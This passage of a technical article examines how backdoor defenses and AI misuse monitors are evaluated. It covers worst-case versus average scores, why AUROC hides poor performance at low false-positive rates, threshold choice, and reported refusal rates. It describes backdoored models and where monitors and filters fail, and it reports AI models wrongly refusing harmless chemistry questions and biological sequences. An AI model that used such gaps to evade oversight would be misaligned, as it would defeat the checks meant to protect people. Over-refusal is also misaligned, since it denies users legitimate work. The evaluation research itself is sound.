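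Abad and colleagues ran every defense with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates some of them. Tuning a defense for a particular dataset might improve its results, but tuning against an unknown attack is difficult, and they note that most of the papers offer no clear strategy for it.

### Ways to report the bad cases

A benchmark that wants to show failures can choose among several statistics. For a defense tested on n attacks:

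- **Average:** (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₙ) / n.
- **Worst attack overall:** the largest of the n attack success rates.
- **Worst attack per input:** the share of inputs on which at least one of the n attacks succeeds.
- **Low quantile:** a score that only a chosen share of the results, such as one in five, fail to exceed. The fifth-lowest of 25 scores is an example.

Suppose three attacks each succeed on two of ten pictures, and no two succeed on the same picture. The average ASR is 20%, and so is the ASR of the strongest attack. But an attacker who can pick a different attack for each picture succeeds on six of the ten, or 60%.

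Researchers worked out these distinctions for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model that has no backdoor. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) argued that the average is not the most appropriate measure for security, and preferred to score each input by the worst attack on it. That suits adversarial examples because the attacker can alter every input differently. It suits backdoors less well because each attack in BackdoorBench produces a separate model, and the attacker cannot switch to another attack once someone has deployed that model. The worst attack overall is a better match for backdoors, unless one model contains several of them, as some of the TrojAI models did.

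Tramèr and Boneh also proved that making a classifier more resistant to one kind of attack can make it less resistant to another. In their simplified task, a classifier must choose between two classes using one strong clue and many weak ones. An attacker who can change every clue slightly can overturn all the weak ones but not the strong one, while an attacker who can make one large change can overturn the strong clue but not the weak ones taken together. For attacks of a certain size, every classifier's error averages at least 50% over the two attacks, so a classifier that errs 10% of the time under one must err at least 90% of the time under the other. Its average can equal that of a classifier that errs half the time under both.

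Models can rank differently by average score than by score under their worst attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended image classifiers on nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Each score was the model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by a model trained specifically against that attack. The best average was 67.76, while the best worst-case score was 3.30. The top three models by worst case ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average. In a separate experiment, training one kind of model for longer raised its average but lowered its worst case, so a developer who watched only the average would have continued training.

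The choice of attacks matters even for a benchmark that already uses a worst case. *RobustBench* (2020) ranks models by their worst case over several strong attacks, but each of its main rankings covers only one way of limiting how far the attacker may change a picture. When *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from that leaderboard under several such limits, their average robustness was 12.3 points below the single-limit score and their worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below it. Switching from an average to a worst case can also lower some defenses' scores much more than others'. In tests of language models protected against the removal of their safety training, *INSEP* (2026) replaced average harm with worst-case harm in a composite score, and one defense lost 7% of its score while another lost 58%.

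### Problems with the worst case

The lowest of several measurements is noisy and biased downwards. Suppose a detector catches exactly 90% of triggered inputs under each of seven attacks, and a tester measures each rate on 100 inputs. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the seven will be about 86% on average, although the detector has no weak spot. With 20 attacks, it will be about 84%. A worst-case score therefore penalises defenses that are tested against more attacks, and two such scores are comparable only if they come from the same attacks and similar numbers of inputs.

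Testing more inputs per attack reduces this problem. With 5,000, the expected minimum in the example rises to about 89.4%. A tester can also use half of the inputs to find the worst attack and the other half to measure it, which removes the bias from picking the lowest result. Keenan and colleagues used at least 4,500 triggered pictures per test, so the gaps in their table are too large to be due to chance in which pictures were chosen.

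Most benchmarks train only one model for each setting, which is a larger source of noise. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR varied noticeably for more than half of them. A minimum over single runs may therefore reflect an unlucky model rather than a difficult attack. Averages are less affected because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Repeating the training runs would help, but it would take much more computing time, and the experiments by Abad and colleagues already took more than 170 days.

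A minimum also discards most of the information. Six of the seven existing defenses in the table above have a lowest score between 0.487 and 0.500, so the minimum cannot rank them, although they differ considerably in how often they fail. A low quantile is less sensitive to a single result and separates them somewhat better, but it can leave out the attack that a determined attacker would choose.

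A worst-case score also covers only the attacks in the suite. Adding attacks can lower it but never raise it, so a good score may reflect an easy suite. According to Abad and colleagues, most papers test a defense on one to five attacks, and none of the five most popular attacks is more recent than 2021. Some attacks are also left out for practical reasons. Keenan and colleagues omitted BadNets because they could not reproduce its published success rates, and two other attacks because the public files were incomplete.

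The variety of attacks matters more than their number, since ten attacks with similar triggers may all test the same weakness. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured how visible backdoor attacks are in three respects and found that no attack was the least visible in all three. The result held after the researchers excluded attacks with a low attack success rate, which might have been hard to see only because the backdoor had failed. A suite of attacks that are all hard to see in one respect could therefore miss a detector's weakness in another.

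There is a stronger argument for the average than any of these practical points. If attacks arrive at known frequencies that don't depend on what the defender does, the expected success rate is the average ASR weighted by those frequencies. Dai and colleagues include this weighted average in their framework as the right measure for that situation. Of the two invented defenses, the one that misses the tenth attack would then be the better choice whenever that attack made up less than 10% of all attacks.

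An average over attacks can be realistic when nobody is choosing the attack. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop trojan-like faults on their own, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. As long as nobody exploits such a fault, it will cause errors about as often as pictures that break the association turn up, and an average weighted by frequency describes the harm well. The case for the usual benchmark average is weaker because it weights all attacks equally. With a deliberate attacker, the frequencies may also shift towards whichever attack a defense misses as soon as that defense comes into use.

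However, even a deliberate attacker cannot choose freely among attacks. Someone who can only slip pictures into a public dataset cannot use an attack that requires control over training, and someone who does not know which defense is running may not know which attack will get through. Users need to know which attack the defense handles worst among those their likely attackers could carry out, and they can find this only if the benchmark publishes a result for each attack.

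## Why can a detector with a high AUROC fail at low false-positive rates?

A detector in use has one threshold, but AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false-positive rates. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random clean input. Suppose 95% of attacks score above every clean input and the other 5% score below every clean input. The AUROC is 0.95, and the detector can catch 95% of attacks without any false alarms. Now suppose 5% of clean inputs score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack. The AUROC is still 0.95, but this detector cannot catch any attacks without also flagging those 5% of clean inputs.

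AUROC hardly reflects how a detector performs at low false-positive rates because they make up so little of the curve. Rates below 1% cover a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC, even if the detector catches every attack at those rates.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the usual way to analyse such problems. It grew out of work in the early 1950s on picking out signals in noisy communication channels, and the psychologists David Green and John Swets summarised it in a 1966 textbook. In a typical problem, a listener has to decide whether a faint tone was present. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* describes a model in which the listener's senses constantly produce random noise, and a tone adds to it. The listener answers "yes" whenever the total exceeds a certain level, called the criterion.

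The listener's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average total with a tone and the average total without one. In the simplest version of the model, both distributions have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit:

d′ = (average with signal − average without signal) / standard deviation

Two listeners with the same d′ can report very different shares of the tones they hear, because one says "yes" only when nearly certain and the other says it at the slightest hint. Signal detection theory separates d′, which measures how well a listener can tell a tone from noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before saying "yes". A backdoor detector's criterion is the threshold it applies to its suspicion score. Moving the threshold moves the detector along its ROC curve, while a larger d′ gives it a higher curve.

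In *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, Swets (1988) applied ROC analysis to medical imaging, materials testing, weather forecasting and information retrieval. He argued that only a measure based on the ROC curve was unaffected by both the decision-maker's bias and how often each kind of event occurs. Much of AUROC's appeal is that a tester can compare detectors without knowing what threshold people will use or how common attacks will be.

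Inferring a detector's TPR from its AUROC works well if clean and attack scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The AUROC is then Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The ROC curves of two such detectors never cross, so the one with the higher AUROC catches more attacks at every FPR. But clean and attack scores can have different spreads. In one article, Swets argued that counts of right and wrong answers cannot be analysed without a model, and that common indices of accuracy each imply one. AUROC can be calculated without a model, by counting how many pairs of clean and attack scores are correctly ordered, but inferring a TPR from it requires one.

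### Three detectors with the same AUROC

The binormal model lets the spreads differ. Clean scores and attack scores are both normal, each with its own average and standard deviation, and the ROC curve depends on two numbers:

- a = distance between the two averages / standard deviation of attack scores
- b = standard deviation of clean scores / standard deviation of attack scores

The curve and the area under it are:

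TPR = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(FPR))

AUROC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Many combinations of a and b give the same AUROC. The table shows three detectors with an AUROC of exactly 0.95.

| Spread of clean scores relative to attack scores (b) | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% | 35% |
| 1 | 22% | 50% | 25% |
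| 2 | 0.6% | 16% | 15% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the first detector catches about a hundred times as many attacks as the third. Suppose the average clean score is 0 and attack scores have a standard deviation of one point. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 clean standard deviations above the clean average. For the first detector, b = 0.5, so the clean standard deviation is half a point and the threshold is 1.16. The average attack scores 1.84, well above the threshold. For the third, b = 2, so the clean standard deviation is two points and the threshold is 4.65. The average attack scores 3.68, which is twice as far from the clean average as with the first detector but almost a point below the threshold. Lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% widens the gap between the detectors, because it raises the threshold by about 0.4 points for the first and 1.5 points for the third.

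The ranking reverses in the last column of the table. If a user needs to catch 95% of attacks, the third detector raises the fewest false alarms and the first raises the most. The ROC curves of these two detectors cross at an FPR of 11%, where both catch 89% of attacks. The first detector is better below that FPR, and the third is better above it. Their AUROCs are equal because the areas between the curves on either side of the crossing are the same size. Below an FPR of about 0.01%, the third detector is worse than guessing because its very highest scores belong mostly to clean inputs.

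Clean scores may well vary more than poisoned ones in practice, since ordinary data contain many kinds of oddities while a trigger tends to look much the same each time. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for poisoned examples among millions of captioned web images used to train CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with text. When they ran their detector on the original dataset, which was not known to be poisoned, some of the highest scores went to placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". In a benchmark, such images count as false positives, and they raise the threshold needed for a low FPR.

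A high enough AUROC does guarantee something. An ROC curve never falls as the FPR rises, so if the TPR is poor at one FPR, it is at least as poor everywhere to the left. The area lost there is at least FPR × (1 − TPR), and it cannot exceed the total area lost, which is 1 − AUROC. Therefore:

TPR ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / FPR

A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 must have a TPR of at least 90% at an FPR of 1%, but its TPR can be zero at an FPR of 0.1%. With an AUROC of 0.95, the TPR can be zero at any FPR up to 5%, as the second detector at the start of this section shows.

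Keenan and colleagues report only AUROC for backdoors in language models. Their detector scored 0.999 or higher on a small model in which a fixed tag triggered the backdoor, so it must have caught roughly 90% or more of the triggered prompts at an FPR of 1%. It scored 0.982 on a harder backdoor, which activated when the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. That is far above the best rival's 0.761, but it does not determine the TPR at 1% FPR. Under the binormal model, that TPR would be 88% with b = 0.5, 74% with b = 1 and 51% with b = 2.

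### How privacy research changed its measure

Researchers who study membership inference ran into this problem and changed what they report. In membership inference, an attacker uses a detector to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. A true positive is a training record that the attacker recognises, and a false positive is an outside record that the attacker mistakes for a training record.

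Papers used to rank these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that both were the wrong measure. Their main example was the simplest attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error (loss) on it is low. On an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members, this attack was right about 60% of the time. But it found no members at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. It was right about only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, but about all of the 1% it rated least likely. Like the detector with b = 2, it did well only at the high-FPR end of the curve, which matters less to someone who needs to avoid false alarms.

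Carlini and colleagues measured seven earlier attacks on the same classifier by both accuracy and TPR at 0.1% FPR, and some rankings reversed between the two measures. The attack with the lowest accuracy, 53.5%, had the highest TPR, 2.2%. It made confident guesses only about unusual pictures, which kept its overall accuracy low, but those few guesses were comparatively reliable. Four attacks with accuracies between 59.4% and 59.6% had TPRs of 0.3% or less.

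Carlini and colleagues introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which had both the highest accuracy (63.8%) and the highest TPR (8.4%). The attacker trains many models, half with a given record and half without, and fits a normal distribution to each group's confidence on that record. LiRA then compares how likely the target model's confidence is under each distribution. Because each record has its own pair of distributions, LiRA avoids treating every easy picture as a member of the training set.

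Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. FPRs below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary plot but three-fifths of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.001% to 100%, so readers can see that part of the curve.

According to Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR) is now widely used. For example, *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.61 for the simple loss attack, but also shows on a logarithmic plot that the attack's TPR at low FPRs is close to chance.

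The newer measure also has an averaging problem. Researchers often pool scores from many records and apply a single threshold, because measuring a very low FPR for each record separately would require an impractical number of models. Jälkö and colleagues show that the actual FPR then varies from record to record. A pooled FPR of 0.1% could mean 0.1% for every record, or 0.2% for half of them and zero for the rest, and this can distort comparisons between defenses. Averaging the TPR hides even more. In an earlier study they cite, the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but it reached 99.9% for some records. A TPR pooled over several backdoor attacks would hide differences between attacks in the same way.

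One team proposed in 2026 that researchers return to AUROC but calculate it for each record with the binormal formula, which needs only the averages and spreads of the two groups of scores. Jälkö and colleagues caution that the result can be biased if the scores are not normally distributed.

A tester can also find the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% after the fact, whereas an attacker has to set it in advance. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that many evaluations chose the threshold using the target model's own labelled data, which a real attacker would not have. They instead set it using models that the attacker had trained. The resulting FPRs missed their targets, and precision often fell from nearly 100% to much lower levels when at most one candidate in ten was a member of the training set. The records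 that LiRA flagged at very low FPRs also changed considerably between training runs, while the ranking of records by score was more stable. They therefore report precision and the attack's consistency across runs as well as TPR at low FPR.

### Other parts of the curve

Partial AUROC is a compromise between the whole area and a single point. The tester measures the area only up to a chosen FPR and usually divides it by the width of that range, which gives the average TPR over the range. Up to an FPR of 1%, this average is about 69% for the detector with b = 0.5 and 7% for the one with b = 2, although their full AUROCs are equal. A partial area is less sensitive than a single point to the exact threshold. But because it is an average, users cannot read the TPR at their own threshold from it, and the tester still has to choose the maximum FPR.

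Many papers report the FPR at a TPR of 95%, or FPR@95. This measures performance where the detector must catch nearly everything, not where it must raise few false alarms. FPR@95 can also rank detectors differently from AUROC. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, which used a patch as the trigger, a general outlier detector called isolation forest had a higher AUROC than the detection part of a defense called SafeCLIP, 0.88 against 0.86. But to catch 95% of the poisoned pictures, isolation forest had to flag 49% of the clean ones, while SafeCLIP had to flag 38%. With a different trigger, isolation forest and another outlier detector had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.89 and 0.88, but their FPR@95 was 43% and 63%.

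FPR@95 suits Huang and colleagues' purpose, which was to clean a training set. A false alarm there only discards one clean picture, while missing a few poisoned pictures may be enough to plant the backdoor. They removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores and retrained the model. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, and the ASR fell below 1% in seven of nine attack settings and was 10% and 15% in the other two. A detector that rejected 10% of a chatbot's ordinary requests would be much harder to justify.

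### Precision and recall

Some researchers replace the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for TPR, and precision is the share of flagged cases that really are attacks. The area under this curve, AUPRC, is popular when attacks are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is the better measure in such cases, 167 of them without a citation. They proved that the real difference between the two lies elsewhere:

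AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (share of clean cases) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

Both formulas average over thresholds set at the score of each attacked case. In the first section's example of twenty pictures, the FPRs at the scores of the ten patched pictures are 0% for three, 10% for five, 20% for one and 50% for one. Their average is 12%, so the AUROC is 0.88. The patched picture that scored 35 accounts for five-twelfths of the shortfall from a perfect 1, although hardly anyone would set a threshold that low.

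AUPRC divides each FPR by the share of cases flagged, which is small at high thresholds, so false alarms there count for more. Swapping the scores of the clean picture at 90 and the patched one at 88 raises AUROC by 0.01 and AUPRC by 0.020, and the detector can then catch four patched pictures instead of three without a false alarm. Swapping the clean picture at 41 and the patched one at 35 also raises AUROC by 0.01, but it raises AUPRC by only 0.005 and doesn't help a user who wants few false alarms. McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting any adjacent pair in which a clean picture scores above a patched one adds the same amount to AUROC, but adds more to AUPRC when the pair is nearer the top.

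AUPRC is therefore closer to what a user with little tolerance for false alarms wants, but it has two drawbacks. Precision depends on the base rate, so a value from a test set that is half attacks does not carry over to a service where attacks are rare. Carlini and colleagues preferred TPR and FPR for this reason. AUPRC can also favour improvements in whichever part of the data has the most positive cases. McDermott and colleagues were concerned about how this affects fairness between groups of people, but it would also affect a benchmark that pools data sources with different shares of attacks. TPR at a fixed FPR also focuses on high scores but does not depend on the base rate.

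### The case for AUROC

TrojAI replaced cross-entropy with AUROC as its measure. Cross-entropy rewarded teams for clipping their probabilities, which means keeping them away from 0 and 1. A detector reports the probability that a model contains a backdoor, and its penalty is −ln(probability given to the right answer). For a clean model, reporting 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.3 and reporting 0.9999 gives 9.2, though both are the same wrong verdict. Suppose a detector reports 99.99% confidence in each of 100 verdicts and gets one wrong. Its average penalty is 0.092. Capping its confidence at 99% lowers the average to 0.056 without changing any verdict. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme wanted to measure whether detectors could tell backdoored models from clean ones, rather than punish poor calibration.

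Capping a detector's probabilities can improve its cross-entropy but not its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. That is a good reason to prefer AUROC to cross-entropy, but not to TPR at a fixed FPR, which also depends only on that order. Switching from cross-entropy to AUROC also discards information about calibration. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures and calls cross-entropy the more difficult one because it captures calibration as well as accuracy. A detector that gave every clean model a 0.98 probability of being backdoored and every backdoored model 0.99 would have a perfect AUROC, but anyone who took those probabilities at face value would reject every model.

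Huang and colleagues report FPR@95 in an appendix but prefer AUROC, because in practice it is difficult to set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of poisoned data. The difficulty arises because a defender does not know which examples are poisoned. But a defender can decide how many examples to discard, as Huang and colleagues did when they removed 10%. A benchmark could report the share of poisoned examples in that top 10%, which would describe the defense as they used it. A defender with trusted clean data can also aim for a chosen FPR. The results of Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that the actual FPR will often differ from the target, so the TPR measured at exactly 1% FPR may not be the one the defender gets. That is a reason to report the TPR at several nearby FPRs, such as 0.5%, 1% and 2%, but not to average over all FPRs up to 100%, as AUROC does.

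McDermott and colleagues make the best argument for AUROC, which is that it is neutral. It gives equal weight to every correction in the ranking, and there is no reason to favor some corrections over others when nobody knows how people will use a detector or how harmful its errors will be. They recommend AUROC for comparing models outside any particular application, and for uses such as early cancer screening, where missed cases are much worse than false alarms. Where false alarms are worse, they recommend AUPRC, provided that fairness between groups is not a concern. The developers of a new detection method may not know which end of the curve will matter, because the method may be used to clean training data or to guard a live service. AUROC is also easier to estimate from a small test, because it uses every pair of cases, whereas the TPR at a very low FPR depends on a few of the highest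 clean scores.

AUROC weights all false-positive rates (FPRs) equally, which is less useful once the application is known. If a detector will screen every request to a deployed model, an FPR of 50% is unacceptable, so there is no reason to give that region the same weight as an FPR of 1%. Even a general benchmark can include the full ROC curves. If one detector's curve is above another's at every FPR, that detector has the higher AUROC and every user should prefer it. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the user's operating point, and a crossing at an FPR of 0.5% is easy to miss without a logarithmic FPR axis.

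## How low must the false-positive rate be, and can a benchmark measure it?

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, ten of which are attacks. Its detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. On an average day the detector catches 9.5 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If p is the base rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is:

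precision = (p × TPR) / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

| FPR | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. Because nearly all the activity it monitors is innocent, he concluded that its usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms.

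The table overstates how many attacks a detector would catch at low FPRs, because it holds the TPR at 95% as the FPR falls. In practice, raising the threshold lowers both. The detector from the previous section, with an AUROC of 0.95 and equally spread clean and attack scores, would catch only 2.6% of attacks at an FPR of 0.001%, or about one every four days. To catch 95% of them at that FPR, it would need an AUROC of 0.999985.

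The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of a detector's alarms that are false. If a company checks models before buying them and one in ten is backdoored, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% is right in 91% of its alarms.

### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

Nobody has to insist that half of all alarms be real. A false alarm that makes a chatbot refuse one harmless request does little damage, while one that sends an engineer to investigate costs more. Signal detection theory sets the threshold by comparing such costs. Lowering the threshold slightly raises both TPR and FPR, and it is worth doing as long as the extra attacks caught save more than the extra false alarms cost. For a detector with an ordinary ROC curve, the best threshold is the one at which:

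rise in TPR / rise in FPR = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which is steep at high thresholds and shallow at low ones. Rare attacks and harmful false alarms both call for a steep slope, and therefore a high threshold.

The table below applies the rule to the same detector, with an AUROC of 0.95, in two jobs, using invented costs. A false alarm leads to a closer inspection when the detector screens purchased models, and to a wrongful refusal when it screens queries.

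| | Screening 20 purchased models | Watching a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of attacks | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | 100 | 1,000 |
| Slope at the best threshold | 0.09 | 100 |
| Best FPR | 45% | 0.08% |
| TPR at that threshold | 99% | 21% |
| False alarms | 8 of 18 clean models | about 840 queries a day |

The company buying models should tolerate an FPR more than 500 times as high as the company watching queries should. A benchmark that reported results only at an FPR of 0.1% would be of little use to the buyer.

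The rule needs a base rate and a cost ratio, and both are usually guesses. If attacks on the queries were ten times rarer than the company believed, the best FPR would fall to 0.002% and the TPR to about 4%.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a version of this rule for activation probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal state as it processes a prompt. These probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false-positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the rate of missed attacks. One more percentage point of FPR was therefore acceptable only if it added at least ten points of TPR. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, those weights would treat one missed attack as being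 as harmful as 10,000 false alarms.

### What companies report about their monitors

AI companies' chatbot monitors mostly look for misuse rather than backdoors, but they too search for rare attacks among ordinary requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop people extracting weapons information from its Claude models. A probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to refuse. It can tolerate so many false alarms from the probe because each one requires only some extra computing.

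In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first version. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher. At that rate, the system would still flag 500 of every million queries. If ten of the million were attacks, at most 2% of the flags would be correct.

False-positive rates are much higher for harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives results for Anthropic's first version on chemistry questions from MMLU and the much harder GPQA. Kramár and colleagues report test results for the probe they selected, but not rates from live traffic. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins.

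| System | Inputs | Share flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | Production traffic | 0.38% |
| | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| | GPQA chemistry questions | 26% |
| Anthropic's later classifiers | Production traffic | 0.05% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Short coding prompts | 0.7% |
| | Very long coding prompts | 1.2% |
| | Harmless cybersecurity questions | 6.7% |
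| Claude Opus 4.8 | Harmless biological sequences | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Harmless biological sequences | 38% |

A false-positive rate is an average over clean inputs. A defense with a rate of 0.38% on all traffic could still refuse a chemist's harder questions a quarter of the time, because few users are chemists. A low rate can also be meaningless on its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only one harmless sequence, but it failed to refuse any of the toxins.

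Published rates also depend on what counts as an alarm. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter for messages between a language model and its tools. In a single run, the filter had an FPR of 11.7% and a TPR of 95% under one convention, and an FPR of 1.5% and a TPR of 0.8% under another. The conventions appear to differ in whether referring a message to a human reviewer counts as an alarm. The filter referred 68.5% of the test traffic. Much of that traffic was malicious, but the two FPRs imply that the filter also referred about 10% of harmless messages, which would mean about 100,000 reviews a day for a million harmless daily messages.

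### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

A detector's operator has to set its threshold before the attacks arrive, but researchers running benchmarks often set it afterwards. Keenan and colleagues, for example, used the threshold with the highest DER.

This choice can inflate the score considerably. The detector discussed earlier, with an AUROC of 0.95 on a model whose accuracy and ASR are both close to 100%, has a best possible DER of 0.88, at an FPR of 12%. Its DER falls to 0.85 when the threshold is set for an FPR of 5%, and to 0.61 for an FPR of 0.1%. A user who could not tolerate 12% false alarms would therefore get a lower DER than the published one.

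The best threshold also depends on the attack. When clean and attack scores have the same spread, DER is highest at a threshold halfway between their averages, so an attack that barely raises the suspicion score needs a lower threshold than an obvious one. A defender who does not know which attack is coming cannot determine the best threshold in advance.

A tester can set a threshold for a chosen FPR using only clean data, because the FPR depends only on clean scores. The tester sorts the scores of trusted inputs, puts the threshold above all but the top 1% or 0.1%, and then runs the attacks to measure the TPR. Keenan and colleagues also suggest a threshold that adjusts to the scores seen in use. Such a threshold would need protection against an attacker who sends many suspicious inputs to raise it.

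Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for several of their tests on clean data, by allowing each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that minimised the ASR on the attacks in the test set. This probably mattered little for their best combination, where equal weights did almost as well.

A threshold set on one collection of clean data may not give the same FPR on another. Two of Anthropic's earlier systems, both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy when they set thresholds on short prompts and then tested some prompts of around 900,000 tokens. One of their probes wrongly flagged 1.1% of short coding prompts and 82% of long ones. The probe scores a prompt by its most suspicious tokens,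 and a longer prompt presumably offers more chances for a harmless token to score highly.

The remedy is to check the threshold on more clean data. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) did this for detectors of watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written. The researchers set thresholds for FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, then measured the rates on 5,000 other unmarked texts. In every case the 95% confidence interval included the intended rate. But at 0.1%, 5,000 texts should produce only about five false alarms, and a count of five is compatible with any FPR from 0.03% to 0.23%.

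### How many clean cases does a test need?

If a detector has a true FPR of f, the chance that it raises no false alarm on n independent clean cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% when f exceeds roughly 3/n. A tester who sees no false alarms in n cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is at most about 3/n. (The approximation is poor for very small n, so the table uses exact values.)

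| Clean cases, with no false alarms | Highest FPR compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 144 | 2.1% |
| 252 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

According to Reese and colleagues, each test set in the first twelve TrojAI rounds had between 50 and 252 clean models. A detector that flagged none of the 252 could still have a true FPR of 1.2%. With only six clean models, a detector that flagged none could have a true FPR of 39%.

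These figures only rule out high rates, and estimating a low one takes more data. With 10,000 clean cases and an FPR of 0.1%, a tester should expect ten false alarms, and a count of ten gives a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The cases must also be independent and resemble those in real use. Ten thousand prompts from a few users, or a hundred models trained on the same data, provide less information than the same number of independent cases because a detector tends to make the same mistake on similar cases.

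Benchmarks that test detectors on individual inputs can measure fairly low false-positive rates (FPRs). CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, enough for a rough estimate at 0.1% but far too few for 0.001%. A company with a popular chatbot can measure much lower rates by running the detector on its own traffic. It does not need to label millions of queries, because the share flagged is an upper bound on the FPR, as in Anthropic's trial.

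Whole models are harder to collect because someone has to train each one. But a buyer who screens a few models can tolerate a fairly high FPR, so a test with 144 clean models may be adequate. It would be inadequate for a public repository that wanted to scan everything it hosts, because at an FPR of 2%, a scan of a million clean models would wrongly flag 20,000.

### Defenses tested only on attacked models

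Most of the backdoor defense papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed do not discuss what the defense does to a model without a backdoor. The share that do has grown over the years, but the information they give is often vague.

For a defense that removes backdoors, unnecessary damage to a clean model is equivalent to a false alarm. Abad and colleagues measured this damage by running 13 defenses on CIFAR-100 with no poisoned images. Average accuracy ranged from 82% with the least harmful defense to 4% with the most harmful. With Metasift it was 13%, so Metasift's low accuracy in the poisoned tests was not a side effect of fighting an attack. Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report clean accuracy with the defense running and no backdoor present.

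### Clean models that look backdoored

Testing more clean models would give a more precise FPR, but some would still cause false alarms because they had developed trojan-like faults on their own. Reese and colleagues give the example of an aerial-photograph classifier that has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army could disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field. Because nobody planted these faults, the TrojAI programme called them "natural trojans" and later "natural vulnerabilities".

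To find candidates, the testers took each team's best detector in the first twelve rounds and listed the clean models that at least half of the teams had judged backdoored. In nine of those rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. Since the teams erred on the same models, combining detectors by majority vote would not have removed most of these false alarms.

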